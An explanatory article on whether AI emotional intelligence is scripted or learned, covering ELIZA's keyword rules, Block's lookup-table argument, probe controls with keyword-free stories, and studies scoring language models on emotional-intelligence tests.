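# Emotional Intelligence in AI: Scripted Empathy or Emergent Sensitivity to How People Feel

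## Emotional intelligence, scripted empathy and learned processing

Emotional intelligence in AI is a computer program's ability to deal competently with human emotions, for example by recognising that someone is grieving and replying appropriately. Programs have produced sympathetic replies since the 1960s, at first by following rules that programmers wrote. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini contain no such rules. They learned to produce text from an enormous body of human writing, and researchers disagree about whether they also acquired some working sensitivity to how people feel or only a stock of sympathetic phrases. The answer matters to many people, since nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to surveys cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

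Suppose someone types, "I still set two plates for dinner. The funeral was a month ago." The message doesn't name an emotion, but most readers would see grief at once. A rule-based program and a language model can both answer it, but they produce their answers in very different ways.

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the best-known rule-based program, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. ELIZA scans a message from left to right for keywords. Under DOCTOR, the script that makes it respond like a psychotherapist, the message's first word, "I", is a keyword, and ELIZA changes it to "you". At the full stop it deletes the rest of the message, including the mention of the funeral, because it already has a keyword and works on only a single phrase. None of the script's more specific patterns for "I" fits what remains, so a catch-all applies, and the program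 prints YOU SAY YOU STILL SET TWO PLATES FOR DINNER. The fourth message to reach the same catch-all would get the reply THAT'S QUITE INTERESTING, whatever it was about.

A language model converts the whole message into numbers instead of checking it against a keyword list. It puts those numbers through many rounds of arithmetic to compute which fragment of text is likely to come next, and repeats this until the reply is complete. A present-day assistant might well reply, "I'm so sorry. A month is very little time, and part of you still expects two people at the table." That reply connects the plates with the funeral, but its wording alone does not settle whether the model grasped the situation. A programmer could give ELIZA the keyword FUNERAL and the answer I AM SORRY FOR YOUR LOSS in about a minute, and some of the model's reply may come from a learned template, a fixed pattern that nobody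 wrote but that the model picked up in training.

### What emotional intelligence consists of

Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed in 1990 that people differ in how well they reason about emotions, much as they differ in verbal or spatial reasoning. *The Ability Model of Emotional Intelligence* (Mayer, Caruso and Salovey, 2016) revises the theory and defines emotional intelligence as the ability to reason validly about emotions and to use emotions to improve thought. It divides the problems this ability covers into four branches.

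| Branch | Typical skills | In the case of the two plates |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving emotions | Reading feelings from faces, voices, language and behaviour | Recognising grief in a remark about dinner |
| Using emotions | Letting a mood direct attention; calling up an emotion to relate to someone's experience | Recalling a loss of one's own |
| Understanding emotions | Knowing what causes an emotion, what follows from it and how it may change | Seeing that a habit has outlasted the person it was for |
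| Managing emotions | Judging how to sustain, reduce or intensify a feeling, in oneself or others | Choosing a reply that does not hurry the writer past the grief |

"Understanding" in the third row means solving such problems correctly, and implies nothing about inner experience in people or machines. The second row fits machines awkwardly because it assumes that the solver has emotions to use. Even for people, Mayer and colleagues concede that there is no strong evidence of a separate ability behind it, and they suggest that test-takers may solve those problems using their understanding of emotions instead. Statistical analyses of their test support one to three underlying abilities, not four. The branches therefore classify problems without establishing what happens inside whoever solves them.

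The psychologists who proposed this model of emotional intelligence insist on measuring the ability with problems whose answers are scored against expert judgement, reference works or, more controversially, the consensus of test-takers. People are poor judges of their own emotional intelligence, and their estimates reflect self-confidence and wishful thinking. A language model's description of its own emotional intelligence is even less reliable, because its training text is full of people saying they care.

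A good score still does not guarantee good conduct. Mayer and colleagues stress that many able people fail to use their ability when it would help, and language models show a similar gap. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models of 2025 a 480-item test based on the four-branch model. OpenAI's GPT-5 came second on the English questions with right answers, scoring 54%, but eighth in head-to-head comparisons of open-ended English dialogue. Kimi K2, from a Chinese developer, came first in dialogue but scored only 47% on the questions. Models that were good at recognising emotions often responded with standard phrases of sympathy followed by a list of solutions.

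Empathy is a looser word, and psychologists use it for several things, three of which matter here. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels and why. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling, such as being afraid when someone else is on a tightrope, an example from Scientific American's *The Good and Bad of Empathy*. Concern, or compassion, is the wish to do something about another's suffering. A friend who received the message about the plates might work out that the writer is lonely at mealtimes, feel a pang of grief, and want to come round with food.

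Affective empathy, which is sharing another person's feelings, and cognitive empathy, which is working out what those feelings are, usually occur together. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, a review of treatments, links affective empathy to brain regions such as the amygdala and the anterior insula, and cognitive empathy to a network of prefrontal and temporal areas. It notes that damage or treatment can alter one without the other. The standard example is psychopathy, which selectively impairs the sharing of feelings, according to *Individual differences in brain structure and self-reported empathy in children*. Sharing nobody's feelings therefore does not, by definition, prevent a system from working out what they are. But people with psychopathy do have emotions of their own, and philosophers disagree about whether cognitive empathy could exist in something that never had affective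 empathy. Most serious claims about empathy in language models concern the cognitive kind.

### ELIZA and the written reply

A scripted response is a reply that a developer wrote in advance and a rule triggers. ELIZA remains the clearest case because anyone can follow the rule by hand for an input such as "I am unhappy".

1. ELIZA looks up each word in its dictionary of keywords. It changes "I" to YOU and "am" to ARE, which leaves YOU ARE UNHAPPY.
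2. It tries the patterns that belong to the keyword "I", in order. The first requires WANT or NEED straight after YOU, and fails. The next is (0 YOU ARE 0 (\*SAD UNHAPPY DEPRESSED SICK) 0). Each 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and the inner bracket for any one of the four words in it.
3. This pattern fits. It splits the sentence into six parts, some of them empty, and the fifth part is UNHAPPY.
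4. The pattern comes with four forms of reply. The first is I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE 5. ELIZA puts the fifth part in place of the numeral, prints the result, and moves a counter so that the next match will use the next form.

The counter's effect is visible in the sample conversation that Weizenbaum printed. When the user mentions being depressed, ELIZA replies that it is sorry to hear it. When the user later admits to being unhappy, ELIZA uses the second reply form on the list and asks whether coming here will help the user not to be unhappy. The rule has limits. "I am not sad" also fits the pattern, because the 0 after ARE matches the "not", and ELIZA would reply that it is sorry to hear that the user is sad. A user who wrote "I am bereft" would get no condolence, because "bereft" is not among the words the rule lists.

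Still, some users were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum had chosen the therapist's role carefully. When a psychiatrist hears about a boat ride and says "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist is ignorant of boats. In such a conversation, the speaker largely supplies the knowledge and insight they attribute to the listener. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret a conversation with a machine. The original program was missing for decades while copies in other programming languages spread. Shrager and an MIT archivist found a printout of an original version in 2021, and Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* how they got it running again in December 2024.

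Later support chatbots combined scripts with learning. People still wrote all the replies, but a learned component helped the systems interpret users' messages better than earlier chatbots had. Woebot, which launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, took users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Its maker, Woebot Health, explained that staff writers composed every line and clinicians reviewed it. The conversation followed a large decision tree, and at some of the branching points a classifier, trained on labelled examples, sorted what the user had typed. Scientific American reported that Wysa worked in much the same way.

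Woebot Health also ran a direct comparison, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned 160 adults to two weeks with either the rule-based Woebot or a version in which a language model generated parts of the conversation. Satisfaction and the sense of a bond were similar in both groups. Users judged that the generative version correctly captured the problem they described 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rule-based version. Yet only 34% of the people with the rule-based version correctly identified which one they had, and the company reported that most people in both groups thought they were talking to the generative one.

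The trial was small, company staff ran it, and they presented the figures as descriptive, not as a statistical test. The language model was also several generations behind current ones. Still, the results agree with Weizenbaum's point about boats. A person's feeling of being heard is poor evidence about what produced the reply. Whether the program identified the problem correctly is better evidence, and the two versions did differ on that. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported that the company would retire the app on June 30, 2025.

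### How a language model arrives at a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and then transforms the result by further arithmetic. The numbers at the last position in the message about the plates can therefore reflect both sentences, which ELIZA's full-stop rule prevents. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with every message, whereas the weights, the billions of numbers that govern the arithmetic, stay fixed after training. The model uses the final activations to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next.

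Developers set the weights by training the network to predict each next token in real text. If the network gave the true token a probability p, the penalty is −ln p, which is about 4.6 when p is 0.01 and about 0.7 when p is 0.5. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting base model can continue any text but has no settled role, so it might follow the message about the plates with a reply from a friend or with the next paragraph of a widower's diary. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good replies, and then on scores that people or other models give to its own attempts.

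Nobody has to write a rule connecting plates with grief at any stage. Still, there is reason to expect training to leave some information about emotion in the weights. What a character in a novel does next, or what a stranger answers on a forum, depends a good deal on how somebody feels, so a network that tracks feelings should predict such text better than one that does not. This makes learned sensitivity plausible but does not establish it, because a network can also reduce its prediction error by learning simpler patterns, such as the tendency of "sorry" to appear soon after "funeral".

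Mark Thornton, a Dartmouth psychologist interviewed by the Association for Psychological Science, compares a model's sympathetic replies to the average of a crowd's guesses at an animal's weight at a livestock fair, which beats most individual guesses because the errors cancel out. He thinks users get a synthesis of human empathy, not empathy from a machine. Averaging may well explain why the replies read so smoothly, but it explains less about how a model fits a reply to a message that nobody has sent before. The crowd all guessed the weight of the same animal, whereas a model has to pick out which parts of everything it learned bear on a particular message, such as one about two plates and a funeral, and the comparison doesn't describe how it does that.

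### Distributed representation and the word "emergent"

ELIZA's information about sadness is all in one identifiable place, a list of four words. A neural network can instead hold information as a pattern across many units, each of which also takes part in many other patterns. This is called distributed representation. It was a central idea of connectionism, the movement that in the 1980s revived the study of the mind through networks of simple connected units, and Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart gave it a classic statement in 1986. Part of its appeal is capacity, since ten on-off units can represent ten concepts if each concept has its own unit, but can form 1,024 different patterns.

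The more important advantage is that similar things can have similar patterns. If a network's pattern for "bereft" is close to its pattern for "sad", much of what it has learned about one applies to the other without a new entry in any list. The same could be true of whole situations, so that an extra plate and an unworn coat in the hall produce overlapping patterns although they share no words. How far present language models represent emotion this way is an empirical question. A distributed pattern would not be impressive in itself, since a network could also spread a crude detector of sad words across thousands of units.

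"Emergent" causes more confusion, because people use it in at least three ways. In the modest sense, an ability is emergent if a model acquired it in training without a developer specifying it. Machine-learning researchers also apply the word to abilities that are missing in small models and present in large ones. Philosophers use a much stronger sense, in which a property of a whole is emergent if nobody could explain it, even in principle, from the parts and their arrangement. A language model's replies don't require the strong sense, because every activation follows by arithmetic from the weights and the text, however hard that arithmetic is to interpret.

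Even in the modest sense, "emergent" needs some care when applied to assistants, because developers specify part of what users see. They write guidelines that ask for warmth and train models towards replies that raters find supportive, so a kind tone is partly a design decision. But they do not specify how the network should tell grief from irritation in a message that names neither, so the claim of emergence is worth testing there.

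### Ability, mechanism, and understanding or feeling

The choice between scripted empathy and emergent sensitivity conflates three questions. The first is how well a system recognises emotions, reasons about them and responds to them. The second is what mechanism produces that performance, whether a written rule, a learned template, a reaction to surface cues in the wording, or an internal representation of the person's situation. The third is whether the system understands or feels anything, beyond performing well.

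Whether a system responds well to emotion, how it produces its responses, and whether it feels anything are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others. With enough writers, a company could in principle script excellent replies to every message on a test and get the same score as a model that uses a learned representation of grief. Researchers might also find such a representation in a model's activations and discover that it has no influence on the reply. Knowing both the ability and the mechanism would still not settle whether the system feels anything, as the separation of cognitive from affective empathy in people suggests. Evidence of feeling, if anyone found a way to get it, would not establish the ability either, since plenty of people feel deeply for a grieving friend and misjudge what to say.

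## What would distinguish a script from sensitivity to emotion

An assistant might answer the message about the two plates with "part of you still expects two people at the table." It could have arrived at that sentence in at least four ways.

A chatbot that replies with sympathy could be following a written script, as the original Woebot did. It could be using a keyword detector that adds condolences when a word such as "funeral" appears. Programmers can build such a detector by hand, as Weizenbaum did, but a network can also learn one in training. The chatbot could be filling in a learned template that it applies to any distress, with an acknowledgement, some reassurance and a few of the user's own nouns. Or its activations could represent who is involved, what happened and what that means to them, and its reply could depend on those representations. In that case it has a model of the situation,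 which does not imply that it feels anything.

A real system may combine these mechanisms, for instance by recognising a loss through a situation model and then phrasing its sympathy from a template. But researchers can construct cases in which the four explanations predict different behaviour.

| | Emotion without a word for it | Emotion word without the emotion | One fact changes the stakes | Two people feel differently | Researchers alter the internal state |
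|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written script | Stock fallback, unless a writer foresaw the wording | Condolences, unless a rule covers the exception | Same reply, unless a rule mentions that fact | One reply, from whichever rule fires | No learned state to alter |
| Keyword detector | No sympathy | Misplaced sympathy | Same reply | A blend, or whichever feeling has the stronger word | Changes the reaction to a word wherever it occurs |
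| Learned template | Sympathy, if the text sounds like distress | Misplaced sympathy, if the text sounds like distress | Same sympathy while the tone stays the same | One sympathetic tone for the whole scene | Turns sympathy up or down in general |
| Situation model | A reply that fits the feeling | No condolences | Reply shifts with the stakes | The right feeling for each person | Changes what the reply implies about that person |

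### Block's lookup table

The "unless" in the row for written scripts makes it hard to settle the matter by conversation alone, because whenever a script fails, its writers can add another reply. The philosopher Ned Block considered the extreme case of this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

Block argued against the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is nothing more than the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Suppose a very large team lists all the conversations in which everything one party says is sensible, and stores the list in a machine. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its next sentence, B. When the user replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C,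 and prints the next sentence from one of them.

This machine could talk sensibly for an hour about anything, including a bereavement, but it only searches a list, and Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster". A member of the team worked out what to tell a grieving person before the conversation began. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the system that produces it. The same reasoning applies to sympathy, so even a good transcript isn't enough to establish it.

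The obvious objection is that Block's machine would be too large to build. He takes an old estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word English sentences, arbitrarily supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and assumes that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. That gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the view he is attacking is a claim about what intelligence is.

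That reply works for Block's purpose, but the objection matters a lot to someone testing a real system. A language model has only billions or trillions of weights, too few to be a complete lookup table. The realistic alternative explanation is a variant Block mentions in passing, a machine that only has to converse as well as most people do and manages it with a fairly small store of conversations and tricks like ELIZA's. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar deflationary view of today's models, on which they approximate Block's machine and are more flexible than a fixed table but still rely on shallow correlations. The keyword detector and the learned template are versions of this idea for emotion.

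Block thinks his argument does not rule out intelligence in every machine, even though people build them all. If a machine had general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, he argues, the intelligence it showed would be its own. The lookup table doesn't qualify because it only echoes the intelligence of the people who built it. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board, and so contributes nothing to the brilliant games that result.

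Language models are hard to classify under this distinction. They do learn, but from text full of other people's condolences, so a good reply to an ordinary bereavement might be close to a copy of what others have written. Copying is a weaker explanation for a good reply to an unusual situation that nobody has written about. Test material therefore has to be new and stay out of the training data.

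One could also agree with Block that the machine is unintelligent, but argue that this is because it only says what others told it to say, not because of its inner processes. This changes little for testing, because a transcript shows neither the machine's inner processes nor where its words came from.

Researchers who look inside a language model need evidence that its reply depends on more than stored responses and word-matching, but they don't need to find anything like an amygdala. Block argues that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could still be intelligent, and that his argument rules out only certain kinds of processing. Unlike John Searle's Chinese room, a related thought experiment about understanding, it leaves open the possibility that a machine with richer processing could think.

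### Controls that a test needs

The most basic control is to use keyword-free vignettes, short stories that convey an emotion through events alone, without any word that names it. Many studies of emotion in language models instead use probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations, on sentences such as "I was devastated by the loss". A probe that detects sadness there may be responding to the situation or only to the word "devastated". Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, compares this to a depression questionnaire that only identifies patients who say they are depressed.

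It is equally important to test how a system responds to emotion words that don't express the emotion. Someone who asks for a six-letter word for "heartbroken", starting with B, wants help with a crossword. Someone who writes "I'm not grieving, I hardly knew him" is using an emotion word to deny the emotion. A system that offers condolences to either person is reacting to vocabulary, as ELIZA would if told "I am not sad".

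A learned template that responds to the general tone of a message can pass both of these controls. A tester can detect it by changing one fact that alters the stakes but not the tone. For example, in "My son said he'd call after his dive. That was twenty minutes ago," replacing "minutes" with "hours" turns a routine wait into an emergency, although neither word has much to do with fear. Anthropic's researchers used the same principle when they varied the dose in a prompt about a drug.

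Stories about two people test whether a system attaches feelings to the right person. "Ana got the job that Ben wanted" and "Ben got the job that Ana wanted" contain the same words. Any method that ignores word order has to treat them identically, whereas a system that models the situation should swap the feelings it attributes to Ana and Ben. The test gets harder if Ben hasn't heard the news yet, because he is presumably still hopeful.

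Emotional stories also tend to be more vivid than neutral ones, so a probe that seems to detect emotion may be detecting vivid description instead. Keeman checked for this with 24 detailed passages on subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats, and the probe classed none of them as emotional. Similarly, if every grief story in a test involves a funeral, a probe that detects funerals will appear to detect grief, so each emotion has to appear across several topics.

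All of these controls concern what a system can detect. A sufficiently powerful probe may work out the answer itself from raw material in the activations, which *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives as a reason to keep probes simple. Even a sound probe result doesn't establish that the reply depends on what the probe found. To test that, researchers need to intervene by changing the activations and observing the effect on the reply. If altering the supposed representation of Ben's disappointment makes everything the model writes gloomier, the representation was probably a general control on tone. A situation model becomes much more likely if the intervention changes only what the model writes about Ben.

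Finally, most tests define the right answer as the emotion that a story's author intended or that readers agree on. A model could match those judgements perfectly and still be wrong about actual people. The writer who still sets two plates might be lonely, or might find the habit comforting. People can misjudge or conceal their feelings, but researchers still need to compare a model's answers with what the person reports, because there is no other way to detect a model that has learned what people typically feel but misses what this person feels.

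### A matched pair, and the battery behind it

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides a public set of 480 short texts with several of these controls built in. In one, a father looks at the statement for his daughter's college fund, which lies on the floor where he threw it. The balance is zero, and his brother's signature is on six withdrawals over nine months, each just too small to trigger a report. The week of the latest withdrawal, his brother sat at this same table and advised him to save more for the girl. The father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again.

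In the neutral version, the father has sorted the papers on the table. The fund has grown by four per cent. His brother co-signed the account when it was opened, and the statement lists six automatic deposits over nine months, the latest in a week when the brothers had dinner. The father checks a figure on his phone and goes back to his spreadsheet.

The two texts are 82 and 81 words long and share their characters, most of their objects and much of their sentence structure. Neither contains "angry", "furious" or any similar word, so a detector of emotion names would find nothing in either. To see why the first father is enraged, a reader has to combine several facts. The size of the withdrawals suggests that the brother was hiding them, and the advice about saving more, given while he was emptying the account, makes the theft a betrayal.

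However, a network could succeed on this pair with either a situation model or a learned template. It could tell the stories apart by detecting that something bad happened in one of them, without representing who did what to whom. This is one reason the battery covers eight emotions instead of only contrasting emotional stories with neutral ones.

| Part of the battery | Texts | Make-up |
|---|---|---|
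| Emotional | 192 | Eight emotions × six kinds of situation × four stories |
| Matched neutral | 192 | One counterpart for each emotional story |
| Moderate | 48 | Milder versions, for eight emotions and three of the kinds of situation |
| Vivid neutral | 48 | Detailed description with no human stakes, such as a lathe cutting brass |

The eight emotions are rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance, and they come from the psychologist Robert Plutchik's classification. The situations include financial betrayal, medical failure and caring for a relative. Each emotion occurs in every situation, which helps to separate emotion from topic. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote every story under a rule against using the target emotion's name, its synonyms, variants of these words, or phrases such as "lost his temper".

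To check that the rule had worked, Keeman ran existing language tools on the texts. One was a contextual classifier, a small neural network that reads words in context and sorts text into seven emotion classes. It correctly classified 5.2% of the emotional stories (about ten of the 192), compared with 82.5% of a comparison set of texts containing emotion words. Random guessing among seven classes would be right 14.3% of the time. The classifier did worse than chance on the keyword-free stories mostly because it labelled them as disgust whatever the intended emotion was.

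The contrast shows how heavily an ordinary emotion classifier can depend on explicit vocabulary. But the stories may still contain verbal clues to the emotion. The classifier was trained on Reddit comments, and a tool trained on stories like these might detect clues that it missed.

The battery has other limits, most of which Keeman acknowledges. One person wrote all the stories, in English and in the third person, whereas people who confide in a chatbot usually write about themselves. The positive emotions are harder to match, because a story that inspires admiration is likely to be more interesting than its neutral version. And since the characters are invented and can't be asked how they felt, the answer key is based on what one clinician intended.

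### Words that give the situation away

A more serious weakness is that some words don't name emotions but often appear alongside them. "Died", for example, is a surface cue to grief. "Withdrawal" is a similar cue in the story of the two brothers, where the neutral version uses "deposits" instead.

Keeman's own checks support this. VADER, a widely used sentiment tool, adds up scores from a fixed list of positive and negative words, with a few rules for cases such as negation. It still rated the emotional stories as more negative than the neutral ones, by a margin far too large to be chance. AUROC here is the share of all possible emotional–neutral pairs in which a tool ranks the emotional text as more emotional, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Keeman's published statistics imply an AUROC of about 0.69 for VADER, counting a more negative score as more emotional, and about 0.73 for the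 contextual classifier. The word list therefore distinguished emotional texts from neutral ones nearly as well as the neural network did.

Keeman counters that VADER was reacting to the events in the stories. None of the 441 strongly positive or negative words it found names an emotion, and the frequent ones include "wrong", "death" and "died". VADER was also very poor at identifying which kind of emotion was present, and on average rated the rage stories as slightly positive and the amazement stories as clearly negative. This evidence rules out a leak of emotion names, but a network that had only learned which words turn up in bad situations could use the same clues, and it could learn much better ones than a general-purpose list contains.

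The missing baseline is a word-based classifier trained on the same texts as the probe. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) reports one for a different set of texts, people's descriptions of situations that go with ten emotions. A probe on the activations of a small Llama model identified the emotion 63.6% of the time, where chance is 10%. A classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 54.6%. Word counts therefore account for about five-sixths of the probe's advantage over chance. However, some of those descriptions contain emotion words, which keyword-free stories would not.

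Removing emotion words may help less than one would expect. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested a stronger baseline that uses static word vectors. Each word has one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that tend to occur near it in a large body of text, and a story is represented by the average of its words' vectors. This method discards word order and doesn't run the story through a neural network. The test used 709 stories about twelve emotions, written by a language model instructed never to name the emotion. On topics held back from training, predictions from these averages were correct 41–51% of the time, against 8.3% for random guessing. The average AUROC for distinguishing each emotion from the other eleven was 0.84–0.88.

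Stories about grief share vocabulary even if the word "grief" never appears, and that overlap was enough to identify the emotion. Barenholtz got 0.75–0.80 without training on any stories, by comparing each story's average vector with the vector for the emotion's name. A small model wrote these stories and may have relied on stock details more than a clinician would, so the figures don't transfer directly to Keeman's battery. But they do show that leaving out emotion words doesn't by itself rule out a lexical explanation.

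Explicit denials of a feeling can also reveal the answer through word choice alone. In a related test on descriptions of pain, averaged word vectors placed injuries described as painless well below painful ones, presumably because words for numbness have their own associations.

Barenholtz recommends reporting every probe result alongside the result from static word vectors on the same items. For AIPsy-Affect, that would mean training two more classifiers, one on word counts and one on averaged word vectors, with the same train-test split as the probe. Each story and its neutral twin would have to be on the same side of the split, and ideally some kinds of situation would be left out of training entirely. The comparison would then measure how much better the probe on the model's activations performs than the two word-based classifiers. Keeman reports no such baseline, so even a perfect probe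 score on AIPsy-Affect would leave unclear how much of the separation came from vocabulary.

Beating the baseline would be necessary but not conclusive. Static vectors record how words relate only crudely, since "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". A network could do better by tracking associations in context and still not represent anybody's situation. Stronger evidence has to come from interventions, and from texts in which the words stay almost the same while the feeling changes. Averaged vectors cannot distinguish the two sentences about Ana and Ben, because their averages are identical. The college fund story could be made a stricter test in the same way, by adding that the father had asked his brother to make the withdrawals to pay for the daughter's first year. The zero balance and the six transactions would still be there, and a system that still reported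 rage would be reacting to the banking vocabulary.

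## Tests with answer keys, and where the answers come from

The most direct way to find out how well a model handles emotion is to give it the tests that psychologists give to people. These tests measure a model's ability but not the mechanism behind it, and if the questions have been online for years, the model may have memorized the answers. The meaning of a score also depends on who wrote the answer key, because what a fictional man feels when his boss leaves can't be checked the way an arithmetic answer can.

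### Five tests written for people

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five published tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Copilot 365 and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025, each time in a new conversation. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the studies that originally validated the tests. The weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 76%.

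In a typical question from the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses what Alfonso most likely feels: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer key comes from appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people evaluate what happens to them. According to this theory, people feel joy when they get something they want and relief when something they don't want goes away, so the right answer is relief. Joy gets no credit, although plenty of people in Alfonso's position might report it.

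The other four tests get their keys in other ways. The guessing rates below follow from the answer formats.

| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Source of the key | Random guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | The emotion a situation causes, from five | Appraisal theory | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The pair of emotions in a longer story, from five pairs | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 20% | 67% | 85% |
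| STEM | The most effective action for someone in a bad situation, from four | Expert judgement | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| GECo Regulation | The two thoughts one would have oneself, from four | Research on which coping strategies are healthy | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | What one would do about a colleague's or client's emotion, from five | Conflict-management theory | 20% | 45% | 75% |

People scored only 56% on GECo Regulation, where picking at random would earn 50% on average. Every question has two healthy options and two unhealthy ones, and choosing one of each earns half a point.

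The instructions probably explain this. In one question, you have just finished an important project and your boss complains that you neglected the others. You choose what you would think, from options that include recalling the client's praise and deciding that the boss is always unfair to you. Someone who admits to the second thought loses marks. A language model has no such habit to report and can pick the thoughts a psychologist would recommend. GECo Management questions are also about what the test-taker would most likely do. The models led people by 30 percentage points on both of these tests, but by 18 on the two that only require choosing the emotion that fits the story. A good part of the headline gap may therefore reflect the difference between knowing good advice and following it.

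The 56% also depends on who took the tests. The original samples were mostly students, with one group of online workers. Schlegel and colleagues later recruited 467 people online for another part of the project. These people averaged 62% on the original tests, two of which were shortened.

The models still do much better than people on questions such as Alfonso's, which are a fair measure of cognitive empathy of a textbook kind. Questions that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that people and models may use the cues in the text similarly. Alternatively, some answer keys may be debatable, which would lower everyone's score on the same questions.

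The researchers then corrected the mistakes ChatGPT-4 had made on the five original tests and had it write new versions of all five, with answer keys. This is harder than choosing from a list, because the writer has to invent a situation that produces a particular emotion and wrong answers that are tempting. Each of the 467 participants took one original test and its new version. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions, close enough for Schlegel and colleagues to conclude that the two sets were equally difficult.

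The old and new tests were equally hard only on average. People scored 93% on the new STEM, against 69% on the original, and 47% on the new GEMOK-Blends, against 68%. On some of the new GEMOK questions, few participants chose the answer marked correct. Either those questions were very hard or ChatGPT-4 had the answer wrong, and the scores don't show which. The new STEU was about as hard as the old one, but people's answers to its questions were only weakly related to one another. Its internal consistency was 0.11 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, and even the original's was only 0.41. Across the five pairs of tests, people's scores on the old and new versions correlated at 0.46. ChatGPT-4 was evidently useful for drafting test questions but not yet reliable for writing answer keys.

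### Whether the models had seen the questions

The STEU and STEM date from 2008, and their full question lists are online, as is the list for GEMOK-Blends. All three may well have been in the models' training data. This problem, called contamination, is much worse for a language model than for a student who once glanced at a past paper, because a model can store long passages almost word for word.

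The published scores allow only a rough check of whether prior exposure to the questions helped the models. Schlegel and colleagues point to public question lists for three of the five tests and to none for the two GECo tests. The models averaged about 80% on both groups, so they had no obvious advantage on the public tests. But the tests differ in format and difficulty, and nobody knows what the models would have scored on the public tests without prior exposure to the questions.

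The new questions are somewhat better evidence. The researchers asked 434 people to rate the similarity of old and new scenarios on a seven-point scale, to check whether ChatGPT-4 had just reworded the originals. Of the 105 new scenarios, 13 got a rating above 5 with at least one original. Most of those shared a setting, such as a messy kitchen or a fear of flying, but told a different story. So the model was not copying, at least not from these tests. However, it did have the originals as examples to follow, and its training data contain many other stories on similar subjects, such as difficult colleagues.

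A stronger check is to alter a question so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. Suppose Alfonso's supervisor is unpleasant to work for and decides not to leave. Almost all the words are the same, but relief is now a poor answer. A model that had memorised the original, or had learned that "unpleasant supervisor" and "leave" go with relief, would tend to answer "relief" anyway. Schlegel and colleagues ran no altered versions, though they cite the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who found in 2023 that trivial changes to puzzles about what other people believe could make the language models of the time fail. They also did not report how well a simple word-based classifier does on the five tests. Barenholtz recommends that comparison for probes, and it would be just as informative here.

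Fresh questions would not remove another, subtler form of contamination. The training data includes textbooks that explain appraisal theory and conflict-management theory, so a model could work out the answer about Alfonso by applying the theory, much as a psychology student would. This is a legitimate way to pass, but it means that a high score mainly shows agreement with psychologists' theories of emotion, and shows agreement with actual people only as far as those theories are right.

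### FACET: newer models, lower scores

AI models look much less capable on FACET, a 480-item test that Lv and colleagues built on the four-branch model. The test is available in Chinese and English, and 300 of its items have keyed answers, in five sets of sixty. In three of the sets, the model has to identify an emotion. In "apparent" items someone describes an experience fairly openly, in "hidden" items the real feeling differs from the literal words, and in "prediction" items the model has to predict how a situation will make someone feel. In the other two sets, it has to identify the most suitable response to a social dilemma and the severity of a suicide risk, respectively. The table below shows the English results, with the models in order of their average on all the keyed items. The last column shows ratings of their open-ended replies.

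| Model (2025 versions) | Apparent emotion | Hidden emotion | Crisis severity | All keyed items | Dialogue rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 38.3% | 72.2% | 57.4% | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 31.9% | 64.4% | 53.8% | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.2% | 33.3% | 58.3% | 53.4% | 1079 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 46.9% | 30.8% | 56.7% | 49.7% | 1080 |
| Grok 4 | 52.8% | 30.6% | 48.3% | 47.1% | 1089 |
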